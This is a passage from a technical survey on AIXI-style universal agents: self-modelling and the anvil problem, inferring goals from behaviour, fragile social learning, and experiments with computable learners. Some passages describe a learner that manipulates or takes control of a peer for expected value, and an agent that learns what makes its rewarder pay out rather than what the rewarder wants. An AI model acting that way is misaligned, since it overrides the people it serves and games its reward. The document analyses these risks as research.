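Lowering every reward by the same amount normally doesn't change an agent's preferences. Here it reverses them, because the missing probability still counts as 0, which is now the best possible reward. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows the true environment avoids certain immediate death if its rewards can't be negative and some other action has a positive value, and seeks it if its rewards are all negative.

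They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying tends to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true risk. Suppose AIXI starts with even odds between a safe world and one where it has a 1% chance of dying at each step. Each new percept is only 99% as probable under the dangerous hypothesis as under the safe one. If AIXI is still alive after 1,000 steps, it puts the odds that the world is safe at about 23,000 to 1. Because an agent can never observe its own death, it can see machines die only by watching others.

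But AIXI's own survival can come to outweigh what it learns from the fate of others. Suppose AIXI has seen many robots of its make fail at a rate of 1% per step. One hypothesis is that all robots of this make, including AIXI's, fail at this rate. Another exempts AIXI's robot and takes 10 more bits to describe. The odds against the exemption start at 1,024 to 1, but they are even after about 690 steps of survival, and after 1,000 steps they favour the exemption by about 23 to 1. An outside observer with the same hypotheses would reach the same conclusion about a robot that had outlasted so many others.

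The anvil is different because AIXI has never put its robot under one, so its estimate of that danger can stay high. This is the same gap in off-path learning. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". If the hypothesis that anvils end the percepts of every robot has a 10-bit advantage over the hypothesis that AIXI's own robot is an exception, AIXI keeps its robot away from anvils.

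However, AIXI's missing probability is a doubtful measure of this kind of danger. Some programs stop printing because they get stuck in a calculation, which has nothing to do with the agent being destroyed. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. They find it just as natural to interpret the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

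On this interpretation, a semimeasure represents a set of probability distributions that each assign the missing probability differently. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate policies with a Choquet integral, a form of averaging that here amounts to assuming the worst about the missing probability. If the worst reward is 0, this gives the same values as treating the missing probability as death. If every reward is lowered by 1, the worst becomes −1 per step, as in the last row of the table, and the agent still prefers the safe action. This interpretation therefore removes the incentive to die, but it doesn't give AIXI better evidence about anvils.

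### Learning from a changed action

Fox mentions an argument that a repair proposed by Cole Wyeth could solve the anvil problem in practice. The repair carefully redefines what AIXI does after its robot has taken an action that AIXI wouldn't have chosen.

As usually defined, AIXI keeps a record of the actions actually taken and continues from there. Suppose it chooses "left", but engineers interfere with its hardware and the robot moves right. The record contains "right" and the camera shows the robot moving right, so AIXI sees no discrepancy to explain. In Wyeth's comparison, AIXI reacts as if it had taken over the controller of a video game from a less competent friend, whose mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game.

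Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions. At each step it uses its past percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen, and treats those choices as its past actions. Its history now contains "left" while the camera shows the robot moving right. AIXI can explain the mismatch because its class contains environments that change its actions before they take effect. Suppose the mismatch occurs 20 times, always when an engineer touches a certain circuit. The rule "touching that circuit reverses my action" then gains 20 bits over the hypothesis that the robot follows or reverses each choice at random. AIXI can learn the rule from harmless tests.

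Wyeth proves that when something interferes with the repaired agent's actions, the agent receives the same percepts with the same probabilities as an ordinary AIXI in a world whose rules include the interference. He concludes that it deals with computable interference optimally. His extension of this result to anvils is informal. If small changes to the hardware temporarily disrupt the robot's actions, AIXI can easily infer that crushing the hardware would disrupt them permanently. It can learn what an anvil does to that kind of hardware by seeing another robot crushed, and it can learn from the harmless tests that its own actions depend on the same kind of hardware.

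Even so, the repaired AIXI believes that something in the world can change its actions after it chooses them, not that a physical machine makes the choices. Observing other computers may not be enough for it to discover that it is part of the world, and Wyeth isn't sure whether this would be a defect in practice. He also warns that a real machine, which could only approximate AIXI, might mistake its own past errors for interference and conclude that it needs more computing power to prevent them.

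According to Wyeth, Hutter has always maintained that AIXI wouldn't drop an anvil on its head, since people have long believed in immaterial souls and mostly stayed alive. One critic replied that pain protects people, and that those who can't feel it injure themselves badly, sometimes fatally. Wyeth agrees that some kind of pain signal would be wise. Engineers could lower the reward whenever the robot's sensors detect damage, and AIXI could learn to avoid damage long before it understood what the signal meant. But a sensor that reacts only to damage would respond too late to prevent the first anvil drop, so AIXI would still need the example of the other robot or a warning from its engineers.

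## Models of inferring what an unfamiliar agent knows or wants

AIXI could learn to heed its engineers' warnings without knowing why they give them. A person who hears a warning usually also infers what the speaker believes and wants. Even perfect predictions of another agent's behaviour aren't enough to determine its beliefs and goals, because different combinations of beliefs, goals and ways of planning can produce the same behaviour.

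### A hand of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how a learner could infer the goals of an agent that may be irrational. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. She would lose only if Bob held the other two tens. She calls rather than folding, so the better hand takes the money.

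Perhaps Alice wants money and judges her chances by the cards. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold beats her, so she expects to win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him with a big win, and judges her chances by his manner. He has been playing very confidently, so she expects to lose, which is why she calls.

Suppose Alice values winning at 1, losing at −1 and folding at 0 if she wants money, but values winning at −1, losing at 1 and folding at 0 if she wants Bob to win. Suppose also that Bob's manner suggests she has a 10% chance of winning.

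| What Alice wants | What she judges by | Her estimated chance of winning | Value of calling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cards | 99.9% | 0.998 | Call |
| Money | Bob's manner | 10% | −0.8 | Fold |
| Bob to win | Cards | 99.9% | −0.998 | Fold |
| Bob to win | Bob's manner | 10% | 0.8 | Call |

If Alice makes the better choice, two explanations fit her call, and they have opposite goals and opposite beliefs. If she always makes the worse choice, the other two rows fit her call.

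Watching more hands can reveal what Alice believed in the first hand without revealing what she wants. Suppose Bob shows his cards in later hands, and Alice calls whenever hers are better and folds whenever they are worse. Either she wants money and plans well, or she wants Bob to win and always does the opposite of what would help him. If she planned the same way in the first hand, both explanations imply that she judged that hand by the cards.

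### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, including what the agent would do in situations that haven't come up, so further observation of the agent could not help.

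Every reward function fits every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. The sign of the goal is also ambiguous. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does. If p is a perfect planner, −p is perfectly wrong and always chooses the worst option.

This matters to a learner that wants to help. Suppose it can arrange for either Alice or Bob to win. Whichever it picks, its choice is the worst possible if Alice wanted the other outcome. A coin flip halves the expected loss in the worst case, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, for any policy the learner follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

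### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, a universal prior favours the shortest. But a pair that fits π has to contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that come close to this limit:

- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero for everything;
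- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

Each pair adds only a few instructions to π, and none is a sensible account of what Alice wants. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, since a planner that just follows π takes about as long to run as π.

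The pair (−p, −R) is about as long as (p, R), because it only adds two minus signs. Even a few bits can matter in a universal prior, but the sensible account could just as easily be the longer one, because a program that stores costs and picks the lowest is about as short as one that stores rewards and picks the highest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the three pairs above. People make systematic mistakes. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A learner needs only the size of this effect to predict the prices, but to infer what people want, it must also classify the effect as a mistake and not a preference. Such judgements vary between cultures and individuals, and people's assessments of their own values even depend on the order of the questions.

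This part of the argument is weaker. If people act by planning towards goals, the sensible pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce their behaviour. The other three pairs would then be slightly longer, because their shortest programs would be built from it. Physics has a similar problem. A record of events can be divided into laws and initial conditions in many silly ways, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments here mostly qualitative. However, the objection assumes that the shortest description of a person contains separate parts for goals and planning. A brain may not divide that way, and an alien mind is even less likely to.

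### Assumptions that restore the inference

People judge each other's goals all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

A common model is noisy rationality, in which an agent makes mistakes at random but makes costly mistakes less often. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If a peer chooses left over right 73% of the time, the learner infers that left is worth about 1 unit more to the peer. This assumption removes the ambiguity of sign, because a noisily rational agent can't choose the worse option more often than the better one.

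But a learner that assumes noisy rationality and leaves false beliefs out of its model will mistake a consistent error for a preference. Suppose a peer opens the left of two doors 50 times because it wrongly believes there is food behind it. The learner will conclude that the peer prefers the empty room, and will become more confident with each repetition.

A learner can allow for particular mistakes. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This can work if the learner's list of possible mistakes includes the peer's actual ones, but the list comes from studying humans. A learner could instead assume that a peer's behaviour was close to optimal in the environment where the peer evolved. This assumption doesn't depend on human psychology, so it could apply to aliens too, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that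 it requires the agent to have roughly the same goals as evolution, and humans don't.

The learner could also examine how the peer makes its choices. If Alice were a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above one half, she would seem to want money. If she estimated her chance from Bob's behaviour and called when it was below one half, she would seem to want Bob to win. These programs can make the same choices, so their code can reveal a difference that their behaviour doesn't. But the learner must know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Neurons have no labels, and an alien's labels would be in a language the learner would also have to interpret.

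All these assumptions are riskier when the peer's reasoning is alien. Someone who assumes that another person is roughly rational can draw on a lifetime of experience as a human. Making the same assumption about an alien still leads to a definite conclusion about what it knows or wants, but if that conclusion is wrong, the alien's behaviour may never show it.

A mistaken account of the peer's goals can do harm even if the learner gives it a low probability. Suppose a learner is 99% sure what a peer wants and can provide 10 units of it. The learner could instead manipulate the peer into pursuing something very easy to supply, which would be worth 2,000 units if the peer's real goals included it. Even at a 1% chance, manipulation has an expected value of 20 units, so a learner that maximises expected value will choose it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this incentive is even harder to avoid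 if the peer is irrational, because taking control of the peer would then also serve its real goals better.

### Choices without outcomes

A learner can rely on a neighbour's weather forecasts without working out the neighbour's beliefs or goals, but it has to see the weather to find out how accurate the forecasts are. When outcomes take years to appear, as with the health effects of a new food, it has to interpret other people's choices using assumptions about how they decide.

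Economists have studied what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) analyses a model in which a large population wants to know a fixed quantity, such as the quality of a product. Each person starts with one private impression of it. In every round, each person chooses one of two actions, meets a random other person and sees what that person chose. Choices depend on tastes as well as beliefs, and nobody sees the payoffs. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule and believes that the others have the same picture of how tastes vary in the population.

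If that picture is correct, almost everyone learns the truth. But Frick and colleagues prove that for any quality and any margin of error, however small, some mistaken picture within that margin makes almost everyone certain of that quality, whatever the true quality is.

Fake recommendations provide an example. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and the percentage of genuine customers who recommend a product equals the quality they believe it has. Another 2% of the population are fakes who always recommend it, but everyone thinks the figure is 1%. In a simplified version of the model, everyone sees all the recommendations in each round and bases their next estimate on them:

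1. The true quality is 30, and private impressions lead everyone to an estimate of 30.
2. They expect 1% + 0.99 × 30% = 30.7% of people to recommend the product. The actual figure is 2% + 0.98 × 30% = 31.4%.
3. A quality of 30.7 would explain 31.4%, so they raise their estimate to 30.7.
4. Genuine customers now recommend the product slightly more often, and the next figure is again higher than expected.

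After 100 rounds the estimate is about 75, and after 500 it is over 99. In the full model, each person sees only one choice per round and weighs the whole record, but beliefs still end up at the maximum.

A lone observer with the same mistaken figure would do much better if the genuine recommendations always depended on the true quality. The observer would see 31.4% in every round, settle on 30.7 and be almost right, in line with Berk's theorem. In the population, recommendations depend on quality only through what people already believe, which Frick and colleagues call decoupling. After the first impressions, no new evidence about the product enters the system to correct the estimates.

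The people in the model also have little reason to suspect a mistake. Once they are certain that quality is 100, they expect everyone to recommend the product, and everyone does.

If people underestimate how much tastes vary, their beliefs can settle on the same intermediate quality whatever the true quality is. More generally, for smooth distributions of tastes, any error about the distribution leaves only finitely many possible final beliefs, each of which results from a range of true qualities.

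### When beliefs are wrong, cycle or stay divided

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, model people who act one after another in a world with two possible states, L and R. Each person sees all earlier choices and one new piece of private evidence, but may misread that evidence or be wrong about how others decide.

Bohren and Hauser find the possible long-run results by supposing that people are already almost certain of one state and asking which state better explains the choices that follow. The better state is the one whose predicted choice frequencies have the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual frequencies. Beliefs can settle on the state people already believe in if it explains the choices better, but they move away from it if the other state does.

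Suppose half the population are independents, who use only their private evidence, and the other half are followers, who also use earlier choices. An unbiased independent would pick the true state 75% of the time. But everyone unknowingly slants their evidence towards R, and the true state is L.

When the followers are almost certain of L, they all pick L, so only independents pick R. The followers expect R to make up 12.5% of all choices if L is true and 37.5% if R is true. The two states explain the choices equally well when R makes up about 23.5%. Certainty of L can therefore last only if R is rarer than that. By the same reasoning, certainty of R can last only if fewer than about 23.5% of choices are L. What happens depends on how strong the slant is:

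| Independents who pick R | Share of R choices when followers are certain of L | Share of L choices when followers are certain of R | Followers' beliefs in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 30% | Certain of L, correctly |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | Never settle |
| 60% | 30% | 20% | Certain of R, wrongly |

People can also be wrong about how many others think for themselves. Suppose nobody slants the evidence, but only 20% of people are independents and the followers think half are. If the followers become certain of the truth, only 5% of choices go against their belief, compared with 15% if they become certain of the wrong state. Both figures are below 23.5%, so the followers can stay certain in either case, and chance in the early choices determines which state they settle on.

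Followers who have different models of one another can disagree permanently even though they all see the same choices. For this to happen, the state each group believes in must be the one that best explains the choices under that group's model. Bohren and Hauser also give a condition under which groups that start with the same opinion can end up in permanent disagreement. Roughly, one group must interpret the most informative choices on both sides as more favourable to R than the other group does.

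### What makes learning robust

Bohren and Hauser prove that people whose models are nearly correct almost surely learn the truth. In the example with the slant, followers who expect independents to pick R 25% of the time still learn the truth if the actual rate is no more than about 47%. The result requires a steady source of fresh information and agreement among everyone on which evidence and choices favour which state. In the example, the independents provide this information, because their choices reflect new private evidence however certain the followers become. *Strategic Observational Learning* (2022) likewise attributes the difference from Frick and colleagues' result to the absence of decoupling.

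Frick and colleagues identify several ways to make their own model more robust:

- If people keep receiving private evidence, a small error about tastes has a small effect. But if that evidence is weak enough, beliefs can still end up far from the truth.
- If there are only finitely many possible qualities, people tolerate errors below some threshold. In the example with the fakes, an estimate restricted to multiples of ten stays at 30, because 31.4% is much closer to what people expect at 30 than at 40. If any whole number is possible, the estimate climbs to 51.
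- If some people know the true distribution of tastes and exactly how many others are mistaken, they learn the truth, and the others come close to it. Even a very small group of this kind is enough.

The last remedy is fragile. The better-informed people know the facts about tastes, but if they are slightly wrong about how many others have those facts wrong, everyone can again become certain of the same wrong answer.

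Recent work has found similar fragility elsewhere. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) models people who are slightly wrong about which earlier choices they get to see. They can then mistake a missing observation for a particular choice by someone else, and arbitrarily small errors of this kind can prevent learning. For any given way of sampling choices, though, a small enough error may still allow learning. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) includes cases where one agent misreads information that another reads correctly.

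Some errors even help people learn from one another. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) describes a result by Arieli and colleagues that when people slightly underestimate the quality of others' information, the expected number who choose wrongly is finite. This mild condescension presumably makes people rely more on their own evidence, so later people can learn more from their choices.

### What a universal prior can fix

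The people in these models go wrong because they give no weight to the correct account of their peers. A universal learner that joined them would give that account some weight if it were computable. Its class would include the hypothesis that 2% of people are fakes and that everyone else believes the figure is 1%, so it would learn to predict the recommendations, including their rise.

A universal Bayesian agent might still not learn the quality of the product. If it had watched from the beginning, it could have learned something from the earliest choices, because they reflect private impressions. But if it arrived after 500 rounds, it would see almost everyone recommending the product, which they would do whatever its quality. No prior would let it infer the quality from those choices, because they no longer contain that information. If all the customers were universal learners, each would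 also have to represent the others, which brings back the grain of truth problem.

Even a steady supply of fresh evidence may be ambiguous. Suppose a learner sees only the independents' choices, and 60% of them pick R. L might be true and they slant their evidence towards R, or R might be true and they slant it towards L. If both explanations predict that 60% will always pick R, seeing more choices never changes the odds between them.

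The learner can resolve this ambiguity if the same people answer many questions and it later finds out the correct answers to some of them. It can then learn which way these people slant their evidence and correct for this on the remaining questions.

Goals are harder to infer than knowledge, because no later percept reveals what a peer wanted. The peer's answers to questions about its goals are only more behaviour, which (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict equally well. Rewarding AIXI for satisfying the peer doesn't solve the problem either. If the peer hands out the rewards, AIXI learns what makes the peer hand them out, which may not be what the peer wants.

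## Experiments with computable learners

Nobody can run AIXI, so experimenters build learners with a much smaller hypothesis class and approximate planning, then test them against other programs or people. These tests can measure how much data a learner needs when its class contains the other agent, and how badly it does when the class doesn't.

The hypothesis classes have to be very small. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested several relatives of AIXI in grid mazes with no other agents. A six-by-six grid with two kinds of tile has 2³⁶ layouts, about 70 billion, which is too many for an agent to keep in memory. One version of their agents therefore knew the maze and was uncertain only about where the reward was, which leaves 36 hypotheses for a grid of that size. The researchers knew of only one earlier set of non-trivial experiments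 with AIXI.

### Approximations that never agree

Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually answer two complaints separately. To the complaint that its predictions depend on the choice of universal computer, they reply that any two choices lead to the same predictions in the long run. To the complaint that nobody can compute the predictions, they reply that programs can approximate them. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these replies conflict, because two computable approximations may never come to agree:

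1. An approximation that someone can act on is a computable predictor. By Putnam's argument, it gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence.
2. Another approximation may give that same sequence a positive probability.
3. Absolute continuity then fails, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem no longer guarantees that the two predictors will agree in the long run. By a 2018 theorem of Nielsen and Stewart, the predictor that allows the sequence must give some probability to polarisation, in which the same evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

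For example, suppose one learner is certain that a peer flips a fair coin, while another gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to "always heads". After ten heads in a row, the second learner is 99.9% sure that the peer will never show tails. The first still gives that outcome a probability of zero, and the gap widens with each additional head.

One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth objects that this would assume more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid.

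If two learners both give positive weight to the true account of a peer, both will learn to predict it, so the argument doesn't show that approximations usually diverge. But a good score from one approximation is no evidence about how another would do against a peer that only the first can represent.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues ran the earlier experiments, reported in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). Their agent considers prediction suffix trees instead of programs. These trees predict the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. The prior favours smaller trees. The agent plans by sampling possible futures at random instead of examining all of them.

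One of its opponents played rock-paper-scissors, repeating rock if it had just won with rock and otherwise choosing at random. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. The agent could use the last 32 bits of its history, which covers about five rounds, and it looked four rounds ahead. With 10,000 rounds of experience, it averaged 0.25 points per round over 5,000 test rounds.

The best possible score is 0.25, and reaching it requires planning. While the opponent is choosing at random, every move has an expected value of zero, so the agent loses nothing on average by always playing scissors. It loses to rock a third of the time, and the opponent then repeats rock, which the agent beats with paper. These certain wins make up a quarter of all rounds. A simpler planner, which compared first moves but filled in the rest of each imagined future at random, scored only 0.20.

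The other opponent played Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards and a single bet, using a fixed equilibrium strategy. The agent could win at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per round on average against this strategy. It scored 0.06 to two decimal places, but it needed five million steps of experience. This was 500 times as many as in rock-paper-scissors, probably because the advantage is so small compared with the luck of the cards.

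Both opponents suited the agent's hypothesis class. The rock-paper-scissors player's bias depends only on the previous round, and the poker player uses the same probabilities in every hand. Veness and colleagues prove that the agent's estimates of value become accurate in environments that its trees can express. These scores show how much experience the agent needs to do that in two small games. If the rock-paper-scissors player instead waited ten rounds before repeating its winning rock, the win would have dropped out of the agent's 32 bits by then, and no tree in its class could express the connection.

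*A Model-Free Universal AI* tested both games again in 2026, with eight runs of each. It compared the Monte Carlo agent with AIQI, which predicts its own future reward for each action and has no model of the opponent. Both agents used the same kind of tree with the same memory. AIQI did better for a given amount of computing time, although the Monte Carlo agent can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The two approximations of a universal agent therefore got different results against the same opponents because of the computation that planning requires, not because of the permanent disagreement that Neth describes.

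### When the true type is missing

Prediction suffix trees can model many simple opponents. A designer can instead give the learner a short list of complete strategies, called types, that a peer might be following. The learner updates its weights on the types by Bayes' rule and plans its best response.

Albrecht (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, tested such an agent at a public science exhibition, where visitors played repeated prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors against it and other algorithms. It was as efficient as the other algorithms and achieved significantly higher welfare and winning rates. Its design allowed for people who switch between several simple types. Presumably few visitors followed any type on the list exactly, so a list can be useful even if it leaves out the true type.

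It can also be useless. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, measure the damage from wrong types by whether the agent still completes its task, and how soon. In their example, a peer plays left, right, left, right and so on, and the agent's task is to make the same move as the peer once. What happens depends on the agent's list:

- If the types are "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", each predicts only about half of the peer's moves. The agent still succeeds by the second round, when both types correctly predict "right".
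- If the only type is "right, left, repeated", every prediction is wrong. The agent makes the wrong move in every round, always expecting to succeed, and never completes the task.

The number of wrong predictions is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Albrecht and colleagues prove that an agent with wrong types does as well as one that knows the true types if the two move through the task's situations with matching probabilities. A designer can check this condition with standard software, but only if they know the true types. Adding a general learning method to the list is a more practical safeguard. In the example, any standard method would soon learn that the peer alternates.

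Albrecht and colleagues also found in their experiments that the prior weights on the types can affect long-term payoffs. They suggest this happens because an agent's first moves depend on its prior and shape the rest of the game. By the time the agent knows which type it faces, a better course of play may no longer be available.

### Detecting a wrong model

An agent can't tell from its posterior weights that the true type is missing, because the weights only compare the types on its list. The least bad type can get nearly all the weight, as in the earlier example of a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses.

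Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a statistical test. The agent scores how well the peer's actual moves fit a hypothesis. It then uses the hypothesis to generate many artificial sequences of moves and scores those too. If the real score is very unusual among the artificial scores, the agent rejects the hypothesis.

They illustrate the problem with five rounds in which a peer chooses among three actions. One of their scores divides the probability that the hypothesis gave to the chosen action by the highest probability it gave to any action:

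| Round | Probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Peer's action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The hypothesis gave every one of these actions a positive probability, so no single round refutes it. But the average score is 0.47, while a peer that really followed the hypothesis would average about 0.81. Such a peer would score 0.47 or less only about 0.3% of the time. (The full method averages over the whole course of play and estimates this percentage from the artificial sequences.)

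An agent that rejects all its types can look for new ones or fall back on a safe strategy, such as flipping a fair coin in matching pennies. Albrecht and colleagues report that the test is accurate and takes little computation. They combine several scores because they don't know of one that would catch every wrong hypothesis. A test based only on a peer's moves would also miss the mismatcher that evaluates ξ, because its moves look random and only the matcher's unbroken run of losses reveals it.

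### Learning to recognise a partner during the game

In more recent work, a neural network trains with many different partners instead of being given a hand-written list of types. In a new game, it has to work out from the moves what kind of partner it has. Researchers call this in-context inference because the network's weights stay fixed during the game and only its memory of the game changes.

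*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) tests this in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The team includes several of the researchers behind the theory of embedded agents, including Meulemans. In each round, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1.

Each learner played half of its training games against another learner and half against simple policies. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew all five at random for each game and didn't tell the learner which kind of partner it had.

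The experiments compared two training methods. The first, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is a practical version of the embedded agent. A small recurrent network reads the game round by round and learns to predict its own actions, observations and rewards. It uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choices towards the actions that turn out better. The network starts with data from 200,000 games between random five-number policies and adds 20,000 of its own games in each of 30 training phases. The second method, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a network's choices by trial and error, without a model that predicts the partner's actions.

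The results depend on both the training pool and the test partner:

| Training partners | Test partner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five-number policies | Particular five-number policies | Learner finds the best response during the game |
| Five-number policies, after which the learner is frozen | New PPI learner, trained only against the frozen one | New learner earns about 0.9 per round |
| The same, with A2C | New A2C learner, trained only against the frozen one | New learner earns about 1.25 per round |
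| Five-number policies and another learner | The other learner | Cooperation |
| Another learner only | The other learner | Mutual defection |
| Both kinds, with the partner's identity revealed | The other learner | Mutual defection |

The first row shows the clearest success, but its test policies belong to the same family as the training policies. Even if the learner has never seen a particular combination of five probabilities, it has seen many similar ones. This resembles Monte Carlo AIXI playing against an opponent that one of its trees describes.

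Only the second and third rows involve an unfamiliar kind of partner. The new learners can use the whole history of the game, whereas every partner in the frozen learner's training looked back only one round. Both new learners came out ahead, but they had trained specifically to exploit the frozen learner, so the results don't show how it would do with an unfamiliar partner that hadn't been trained to exploit it.

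### Why a good learner can still be exploited

A learner can predict an exploiter correctly and still score low against it. Suppose a partner cooperates 80% of the time after a round in which the learner cooperated, and always defects after a round in which the learner defected. If the learner always cooperates, it averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 per round and the partner 1.2. If the learner always defects, both soon score 0 per round. By cooperating, the learner gives up 1 point now but raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by 80 percentage points, which is worth 1.6 points. So the learner's best response is to keep cooperating, even though it scores half as much as the partner.

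Game theorists call this extortion, and it works only on players that adapt. Weis and colleagues describe the PPI exploiter's strategy as a fairly regular form of extortion, so the frozen PPI learner may have understood its partner well enough and responded sensibly. The A2C exploiter behaved more irregularly, and Weis and colleagues suspect a complex strategy tailored to that opponent. That looks more like a failure of inference, although they also consider that the frozen PPI learner may just have been harder to exploit.

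Extortion also explains how the learners in the mixed pool came to cooperate. Playing against the simple policies teaches them to adapt, which makes them vulnerable to extortion. Each learner then tries to extort the other, and each attempt rewards the other for cooperating. When Weis and colleagues trained two PPI extortionists against each other, both became more cooperative. Pairs of A2C extortionists also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later switched to mutual defection.

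This is only weak support for the theory of embedded agents, in which cooperation comes from treating one's own choice as evidence. A2C learners don't predict their own actions alongside their partner's, but they also reached cooperation in the mixed pool, so pressure from extortion seems to be enough to produce it.

### From small classes to a universal prior

Every artificial partner in these experiments is a program, so AIXI's class would contain all of them. When a learner fails to recognise a partner, the cause may be the learner's small class, its training or its limited computation, and AIXI has none of these limits. If the laws of physics are computable, the experiments can't include a peer outside AIXI's class.

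The successes are just as hard to generalise. Veness and colleagues gave their agent trees that suited opponents with short memories, and Weis and colleagues trained their networks on the same family of policies they used in the first test. An agent with a universal prior has to find the right family among all computable ones, and none of these experiments measures how much data that would take. Dominance also does not limit a trained network's errors with a partner unlike any in its training pool.

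An exploiter that profits from a learner's prediction errors resembles Putnam's opponent, except that it finds the errors by trial and error instead of calculating them. AIXI is much less vulnerable to this, because its total prediction error against any computable opponent is bounded. But AIXI could still be extorted. If its partner followed the 80% rule permanently and AIXI explored enough to learn it, AIXI would cooperate and earn 0.6 per round, since no other policy earns more. It might get a better deal only if the partner were also learning, because refusing unfair terms might then teach the partner to offer fairer ones.
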